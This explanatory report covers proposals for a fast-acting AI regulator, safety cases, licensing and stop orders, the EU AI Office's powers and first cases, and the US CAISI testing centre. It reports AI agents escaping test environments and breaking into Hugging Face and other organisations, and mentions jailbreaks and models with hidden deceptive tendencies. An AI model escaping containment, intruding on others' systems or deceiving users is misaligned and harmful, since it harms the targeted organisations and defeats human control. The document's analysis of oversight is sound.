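# A Fast-Acting AI Regulator: Approving Risk Assessments, Licensing Models and Blocking Deployment

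## What a fast-acting AI regulator would do, and who proposed it

A fast-acting AI regulator is a public body that can judge the most capable AI models, decide whether a developer may train or release them, and halt a release in time to prevent harm. The European Union has built part of one, while the United States has a testing centre that cannot block anything. The phrase comes from a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called for "fast-acting, tech-savvy institutions for AI oversight". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the scientists behind modern machine learning. Their 23 co-authors included Andrew Yao, China's first winner of the Turing Award, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on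 AI.

Their complaint was largely about timing, because spending on training leading models was tripling every year and a law written for one generation of systems could be out of date by the next. They said national institutions therefore needed strong technical expertise, "the authority to act swiftly" and far more money than governments planned to give them. The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

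Such an institution would require developers to register their most powerful systems, report incidents, and give outside auditors deep access from the start of development, including the ability to look inside a model and retrain it. Risk assessments would be mandatory, with consequences for developers that failed them. For exceptionally capable systems, such as autonomous ones that could evade human control, governments would have to be ready to license development, and to halt development and release until adequate protections existed. The strictest requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. This design was partly meant to win political agreement, since people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what should happen if it advances quickly. Small, predictable models and low-risk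 academic research would face little paperwork.

The proposal departs furthest from ordinary software practice in its burden of proof. A company can usually sell software until someone shows that it does harm, but Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to show in advance that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They gave two main reasons. First, tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in testing may manage it in a slightly different setting or after a later upgrade. Second, developers know their own systems well, whereas it was unclear whether governments could quickly build the expertise to do the testing themselves.

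The second reason doesn't quite fit the rest of the plan, because a regulator that cannot test a model well may also fail to notice that a developer's argument is weak. Shifting the burden therefore reduces the state's need for experts without removing it. The authors allowed for this. In their scheme, governments still set the risk thresholds, employ experts and outside auditors to check what developers submit, and hold developers liable when a safety claim turns out to be false.

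The *Science* paper is only a few pages long and lists powers without designing an office. It sets no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal. Some of the design work already existed in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It compares two ways of enforcing safety standards. A supervisory authority can punish a developer after it breaks the rules, or the law can require a licence before the developer acts. *Frontier AI Regulation* is more hesitant about licensing than the *Science* paper, and suggests that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might create burdens out of proportion to the risk.

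Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched how a government could tighten its oversight of frontier AI in steps. Developers would first notify the government of a large training run, later have to submit a risk assessment before starting it, and eventually need approval. For releases, they would first share test results and later have to wait for authorisation. To encourage participation, governments could make access to large concentrations of advanced AI chips conditional on compliance.

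The question became urgent in 2026. In June the US government's use of export-control law led Anthropic to withdraw two models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that no law written to govern AI brought about the withdrawal or ended the break-in. By September the heads of the largest laboratories were saying publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

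### The basic terms

Frontier models are the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the EU's AI Act, a "general-purpose AI model" is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause.

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as ones that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a given model had them. A company also needs to know in advance whether the law covers it, so the usual test is how much computation is used in training. According to the National Law Review, California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 elementary arithmetic operations, and the state's technology department must review the definitions every year. Belfield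 defended this kind of threshold as a stand-in for risk, because a developer knows the size of a training run beforehand but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. He accepted that the case would weaken if better algorithms let developers do more with less computation.

A risk assessment is a developer's documented account of the harms its model could cause, how likely they are and what limits them. A safety case, which is more demanding, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes their traditional form, in which engineers maintain the case throughout the system's life. Test results or a list of good practices the developer followed do not make a safety case on their own, because the developer also has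 to explain why the results are enough.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, gave a sketch of what this could look like for a model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account:

- The scope states who can use the model and which safeguards are in place. It also says when the case expires. The developer must write a new one after training the model further with more than 10% of the original computation, or once improvements in prompting and surrounding software exceed an allowance for one year of progress.
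- The objective is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year.
- The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried, because it does not cross a set of capability red lines.
- The evidence includes test results, a report by outside specialists who attacked the model to find its weaknesses, and a record of how experts chose the red lines.

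No set of tests directly measures a probability of one in ten million, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the reasoning that connects the tests to the number, and a reviewer has to look for flaws in that reasoning. Buhl and colleagues did not present their sketch as sufficient for a real model. They also reported an older criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Practitioners mostly consider the method effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

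A licence is official permission that a developer must hold before it may train or release a model. It can cover an activity, as when a drug maker needs approval for each medicine, or a company, as when a bank needs a licence to operate. Anderljung and colleagues thought requiring a licence only for release might be too late, because thieves can steal a model before release and developers often use new models internally first.

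A stop order is a binding order to delay, restrict, withdraw or shut down a model. If the regulator is slow to act, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, while one subject only to stop orders stays on it. Such powers are rarer than talk of "kill switches" suggests. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven.

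### Writing standards, testing and forbidding

Government bodies that work on AI can have at least three different jobs, but public discussion often treats any body with "AI safety" or "AI standards" in its name as a regulator. To see how little these jobs overlap, suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Monday. On the Thursday before, a test shows that the model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's computer network.

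A body that writes standards can do almost nothing to change what happens on Monday. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. Such an agency can improve the recommended test or publish guidance on safeguards against such attacks, which may make the next model safer. If the standards are voluntary, even that depends on whether the developer follows them.

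A testing body may well have found the problem in the first place. The clearest example of such a body is the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that it is "not a regulator", that it does not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its US counterpart, at NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and was renamed CAISSI in October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists evaluations and voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks, but no power to block a release. In the example, a tester can tell the developer what it found and warn ministers, but the developer can still release the model on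 Monday if it thinks the finding is overblown. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe independent evaluators today as generally able to look and warn but not to stop anything.

A regulator with the power to forbid can also keep a model off the market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer reduce a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", and also to request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could therefore ask the developer in the example to fix the weakness or keep the model off the European market, and could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it did not comply.

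One organisation can hold more than one of these jobs. The AI Office can also run its own evaluations, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* sets out. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts AI with road safety, where one US agency both crash-tests cars and sets national safety standards. In Britain, some people want the testing institute to become the regulator, while others reply that companies would then cooperate less with its research. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) leans towards keeping the institute as a separate source of expertise that informs an independent regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre is separate from the bodies that enforce the rules.

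There is a good case for that separation, but it slows the response. If the tester finds the problem on Thursday, a different body may not be able to understand the finding, trust it and act on it by Monday. Having no regulator is worse. The British institute's free testing software, Inspect, survived the institute's change of name and narrower mandate, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that such tools give only partial protection when nobody has the authority to act on the results.

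### What "fast" means

The *Science* paper uses speed as a single virtue. In practice a regulator can be quick in one respect and very slow in another.

The tests and thresholds a model has to meet are hard to change quickly in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that creating a new agency could take years, and that courts can throw out a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. An agency therefore has to do a lot of research before the formal process begins.

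One way around this is to do the slow work in advance, which is the idea behind Bengio and colleagues' automatic triggers. The FDA does something similar for medical devices that change after approval. The manufacturer specifies a range of acceptable changes beforehand, and only a change outside that range needs a fresh review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* suggests adapting this approach to frontier models. It would probably help with foreseeable upgrades, but it would help much less with unexpected capabilities, which worry the *Science* authors most.

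Speed can also refer to the review period, the time a regulator has to decide on a submission after receiving it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long a system takes to build alongside how long it takes to check. If checking takes longer than building, reviewers fall further behind with every model. Shortening the deadline does not by itself solve this, because an understaffed reviewer can meet any deadline by reading less carefully.

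Stopping a model also takes time after the decision is made, and the period in which an order would work can be very short. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and shared the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only with approved researchers. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. After that, an order to Meta could not have recalled the copies. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, an order can still stop it months after release, provided someone has the legal authority to give it.

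Finally, regulators make mistakes, and how quickly they can reverse them matters. A wrongful stop cuts off hospitals, businesses and researchers who were using the model safely, and the developer may permanently lose customers. Existing law gives little guidance on this, and none of the forty instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Quick reversal also makes it easier to justify stopping a model on incomplete evidence, because a mistake would last days rather than months. If a regulator approves a model that turns out to be dangerous, it also needs to correct that mistake quickly, by ordering a stop.

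## The EU AI Office: its powers and its first cases

The EU AI Office is the closest existing body to the regulator that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called for in *Science*. It can demand a developer's documents, test the developer's model and have it taken off the European market. But it does not license models. A company can release a new frontier model in the EU without anyone's approval, so the Office has to find any problem itself, often after people have started using the model.

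### Who takes the decisions

The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. It sits in DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Henna Virkkunen, one of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, is the politician responsible for it.

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the resulting text. In it, "AI Office" is the name of one of the Commission's functions, and every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. The Office's staff therefore monitor developers, talk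 to them and evaluate their models, while the Commission makes formal decisions, such as designating a model, making a developer's promises binding or imposing a fine.

Centralizing enforcement in the AI Office has an advantage. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce, some with too few resources and inconsistent results. For models, the member states mostly advise. Their representatives sit on the Board, which the Office must consult before it evaluates a model. This arrangement may not last, since the Commission must report by August 2029 on whether the EU needs a separate agency.

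The July amendments also extended the Office's remit from models to some products built on them. It now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include a chatbot like ChatGPT. Its investigators have stronger powers over these systems than over models. They can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices, whereas under the articles on models the Commission can only ask for documents and access. This difference has limited effect for now because the Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems will not start to apply until December 2027. Until then, the Office mainly polices these products for banned practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

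### Which models count, and what their developers must do

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold without a new law.

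The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The Office may therefore hear about a model during training, but the notification doesn't start any waiting period. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of registered users. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

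Every developer of a general-purpose AI model has to keep technical documentation, give other companies enough information to build on the model safely, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
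- It must report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay.
- It must protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers who publish their model's weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

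The developer does all of this itself. The Act doesn't require an official to approve the risk assessment before release, so there is no review period. EU law does require something like prior approval for a few AI products, though not for frontier models. An outside body must check some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, before they can go on sale, and the Office is now responsible for those checks when the system falls within its remit.

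A model's presence on the EU market shows only that the developer decided to release it and that the Commission has not removed it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, therefore gives a common but too generous description of the law when he writes that Europeans can trust, at least in theory, that a model available in the EU is safe to use. Some of the most advanced models may well arrive in Europe a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work, as Bertuzzi says, but the companies would be choosing that delay to avoid trouble later.

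The Act contains very little detail on what a good risk assessment looks like. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides that detail. Outside experts, including Bengio, drafted the voluntary code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, and Meta is the most prominent company that did not.

Signing the code gives a developer limited legal protection, and a developer that follows it can still face an investigation. Until a formal European standard exists, a company can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties. Following such a standard will create a "presumption of conformity", which means that the Commission will start by assuming that the developer complies with the duties the standard covers. Under the EU's amending regulation, the code creates no such presumption, and the Commission can no longer give a code general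 validity across the EU.

Signing the code brings mostly practical benefits. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in signatories, while other developers can expect more requests for information and have to supply more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, has to show that it meets the same duties by other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses.

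### From an alert to a fine

Since nobody has to approve a model in advance, a lot depends on how the Office learns that something is wrong. Companies that build on a model can file complaints about its developer, and the Office runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with developers. The most formal warning comes from the scientific panel of 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment to two-year terms on 1 June. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Bengio and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

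The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of members must approve an alert, while a third can authorise a request for information. After an alert, the Commission may use any of its powers over the model once it has informed the Board, but it doesn't have to, and the Act sets no deadline for a response.

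#### Asking for information

Article 91 allows the Commission to request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach, so it can send the same questions to a whole industry. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Office may talk informally with the developer beforehand. Until August 2026, such exchanges were voluntary. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen said earlier in the year that requests and, where necessary, access to models would then "become mandatory".

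#### Evaluating the model

Under Article 92, the Office can test a model itself after consulting the Board. It can do this if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can request access to the model through its API or deeper access, including to the source code.

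Christoph describes the Office's powers as escalating from requesting documents to testing models to issuing orders. Most cases will probably follow that order. But the Commission can investigate systemic risk without showing that the developer's documents were inadequate, which could save weeks when a model looks dangerous.

#### Ordering changes or removal

Article 93 sets out what the Commission can request "where necessary and appropriate":

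- It can tell a developer to meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose AI models, or the rule that foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU.
- It can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious concern about it.
- It can tell a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines these last two terms for AI systems: withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall also returns or disables what customers already have.

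Oddly, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, but the harsher step of removing the model need only be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, it lets the Commission order removal based on documents alone, though a developer would surely argue that this was disproportionate if nobody had tested the model. The power to order compliance also does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a developer's risk assessment is poor, the Commission can therefore either order a remedy after evaluating the model, order the model's removal, or fine the developer for the breach.

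Many cases may end before any of this happens. The Office can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding against them. A binding commitment is probably the quickest way to get a safeguard in place when the developer is willing, but the Commission may accept a vague promise because it wants to close the case.

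#### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the developer, intentionally or through negligence, broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored a measure requested under Article 93. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The ceiling is lower than the 6% allowed under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, and the 7% that the AI Act itself allows for banned practices.

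Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. These safeguards take time, and Articles 91 to 93 set no deadlines for the Commission.

### The first four months

Two incidents that came to light just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers gave the Office its first big cases.

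- **July 2026.** OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two of its models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The Next Web called it the first documented case of its kind.
- **31 July.** Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- **2 August.** The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.
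- **29 August.** The Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. One set dealt with safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.
- **9 October.** The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, as the European Commission's page on the panel records. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Among other things, the Office wanted to know whether they ran models in environments that the models could not break out of.
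- **14 October.** Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, as Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, recounted three days later.
- **4 December.** Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision could slip to January.
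- **6 December.** No proceedings had opened. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson who said that it had "only sent requests for information". Both companies had replied, and the Commission was still assessing what they sent.

The relationship between the August and October requests is not entirely clear. Bloomberg's sources say that in October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, including whether they had harmed any EU-based organisation. The August questions were about security more generally, and the Commission has not publicly named the companies that received them. The two companies probably received the general questions first and the specific ones later.

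This is a quick start for EU enforcement. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, within months of the rules taking effect. None of the early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. But the Commission is still slow compared with the technology. It asked about the break-ins more than two months after learning of them, and new generations of models arrive every few months. That pace may be good enough for working out what went wrong in July, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that was still breaking into other people's computers.

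Only about 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, so it also has to choose its cases carefully. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was expected to start with priority issues widespread among developers, such as safety and security. But Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that "enforcement should not be headline-driven" and should cover threats to fundamental rights as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped the Office would avoid "niche concerns" and work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms.

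The August requests covered more than one subject, and one set concerned copyright and training data. But the only companies reported to face formal proceedings are the two whose agents broke into other organisations. Putting those cases first seems right, given how serious the incidents were. The cases are also legally difficult and could provoke the US government.

### Whether the Act covers models still under test

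Both companies' agents broke out during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. A separate exclusion covers models that exist solely for scientific research, but it would be hard to apply to models that a company intends to sell.

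On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover these agents because they were still being tested and nobody had released them to customers. Constantin reports that lawyers consider testing exempt under Article 2(8), the research exemption. Article 2(8) still requires testing to follow other EU laws, but the AI Office does not enforce them.

The broad reading comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use, and to secure the model and its hardware. It would be hard to see why lawmakers included the word "development" if developers could ignore everything that happened before release.

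But some risks begin in development and only matter later, for example when training gives a model a hidden tendency to deceive its users. A developer that releases such a model has to trace the risk back to its source, and the word "development" in Article 55 may refer only to this. The duty would then apply to the released model, without giving the Office any authority over the tests. The narrow reading therefore looks stronger for a model that nobody has yet released in the EU.

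Much may depend on which models took part, because the exclusion covers only testing done before a model reaches the market. The Next Web identified one of OpenAI's two models as Sol, which it called the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe when the agents escaped, OpenAI's duties under Article 55 had already begun and the exclusion would not help it much. OpenAI might reply that it was testing a new version, and the two sides would then have to argue about when a modified model becomes a different one. The same questions apply to the Claude model in Anthropic's tests.

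Article 2(8) also provides that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that the tests became real-world tests once the agents reached other organisations' live systems. This argument is less convincing, because the Act's other provisions on real-world testing describe trials that a company sets out beforehand in a written plan, not accidental escapes.

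Timing could cause a further dispute. The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only in August 2026, and both companies disclosed their incidents before then. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice will probably have to decide how far the Act reaches, which could take years.

If the narrow reading prevails, the Office will have little power over what developers do with a model before release unless lawmakers amend the Act. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that requiring a licence only for release might come too late. If the broad reading prevails, the Commission's most useful power will be to order safeguards, such as stronger barriers between test environments and the internet, because taking a model off the European market would not stop its developer from running it in its own laboratory.

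## The US centre inside NIST: testing without power to block

The US arrangement is almost the opposite of the EU's. CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, often examines frontier models before their public release, when the EU's AI Office may have no authority over them. But CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, fix it or hold it back. Congress has never defined the centre's job in law, so the White House and the Commerce Department can change it when they like, as they did several times in 2026.

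### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden, and put NIST in charge of it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the institute's first year. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

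The institute published its first results that November, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its testers compared the model with the previous version and with two OpenAI models on biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and found that publicly known ones made the model give answers it should have withheld. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 model followed on 18 December. The institute called this a pre-deployment evaluation, but OpenAI had released the full model 13 days earlier, so outsiders could not have used the report to argue for a delay.

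President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and kept it inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations and study foreign models. Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", probably including the EU's AI Act, a task that fits poorly with neutral testing.

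On 5 May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do without them. Specialists from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit Trump's AI policy. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier laboratory was now taking part, though Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

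This was probably the centre's high point. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department took down its web page about the new agreements the same month without explanation. The White House had already removed the centre's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST has stood in since.

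In June the administration also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links this to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that published findings help other researchers and had made businesses aware of security flaws in Chinese models. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick that the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in those models.

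The halt wasn't total. Khanna's own letter cites a July assessment on NIST's website, in which the American and British testers found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The centre has also continued to publish guidance. In October, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises the practices, which include being able to cut an agent off quickly and carrying out a risk assessment before starting a training run.

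### What NIST gives the centre, and what it lacks

NIST has long tested technology that companies submit by choice. Since 2017 it has ranked facial recognition programs by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, and buyers use the rankings to compare products. Brookings argues that a testing body inside NIST could do the same for frontier models.

Facial recognition testing is an imperfect comparison. A company whose program does well in NIST's tests gains customers, so it has a commercial reason to take part. An AI developer gains much less from learning that its model would be useful to a hacker, and it may lose money if the finding delays a release. A model's danger is also harder to score than a program's accuracy at matching faces.

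Still, the developers take part, and they seem to value the centre. Budd called its staff a "trusted resource" for the leading laboratories, and the Associated Press reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Part of the attraction is expertise. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The centre's weakness probably helps too, because handing over a model with its safeguards removed is less risky for a company if the recipient cannot fine it.

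The centre is weak for several reasons. It has no statute of its own, so it has little protection against changes like those it went through in 2026. A law could fix its remit and require it to publish, though it might not stop a president from replacing its director. The centre also has no right to see a model, so a company with something to hide could decline to share it. It cannot block a release or punish a developer that ignores a warning, and there is no American regulator to which it could pass a case. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law creating broad powers to regulate AI, and the bills to strengthen CAISI have not changed this.

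According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. When the government used export-control law against two Anthropic models in June, CAISI appears to have tested one of them only days earlier, and officials briefed Fall on what that model could do. Transformer reports that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

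CAISI's lack of legal power can't fully explain its limited influence, because Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either and seems to have more influence. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that weren't listed, since some of its work is classified and companies choose what to publish. The British institute has several times CAISI's budget, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A tester with no formal authority can evidently get results if it has enough staff and someone in government pays attention.

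### Whether testers should also be enforcers

As in Britain, the main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies might share less with a tester that could also punish them. Separation may also be good for the science, because the methods for testing AI models are immature and researchers need to be able to say that last year's test was poor. An enforcer that has taken a model off the market because of that test has a strong reason to defend it, especially in court.

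The case for combining testing and enforcement in one agency rests on access and speed. A tester that relies on goodwill sees only what a company agrees to show, and companies are likely to cooperate least when they have the most to lose. An enforcer can demand the model, and if it has its own testers, it avoids the delay of a handover between agencies.

Events in 2026 weaken both arguments. The White House removed CAISI's director and restricted its publications, even though a tester without power might seem of little interest to politicians. Putting testers and decision-makers in the same department also does not guarantee that they talk to each other. Transformer found that CAISI's test results barely affected the decisions of the officials who run export controls, who also work in the Commerce Department.

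A workable compromise would keep CAISI as a tester but require whichever agency can stop a model to respond to its findings by a fixed date. That agency could also order a company to provide access if it refuses. Companies would have less reason to be open, because a bad result could reach an agency able to stop their model, but the government would depend less on their openness. The centre's place in the Commerce Department also matters, because the department's main mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre elsewhere.

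### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Until 2026 the Trump administration mostly treated government review of AI models as a threat to innovation. It changed course after models appeared that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026), the catalysts were Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Section 3 of the resulting White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system for reviewing such models before release.

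The order gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. They had 60 days and had to consult the director of NIST, among others. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary in the consultations, so even this modest role for the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, was a late addition.

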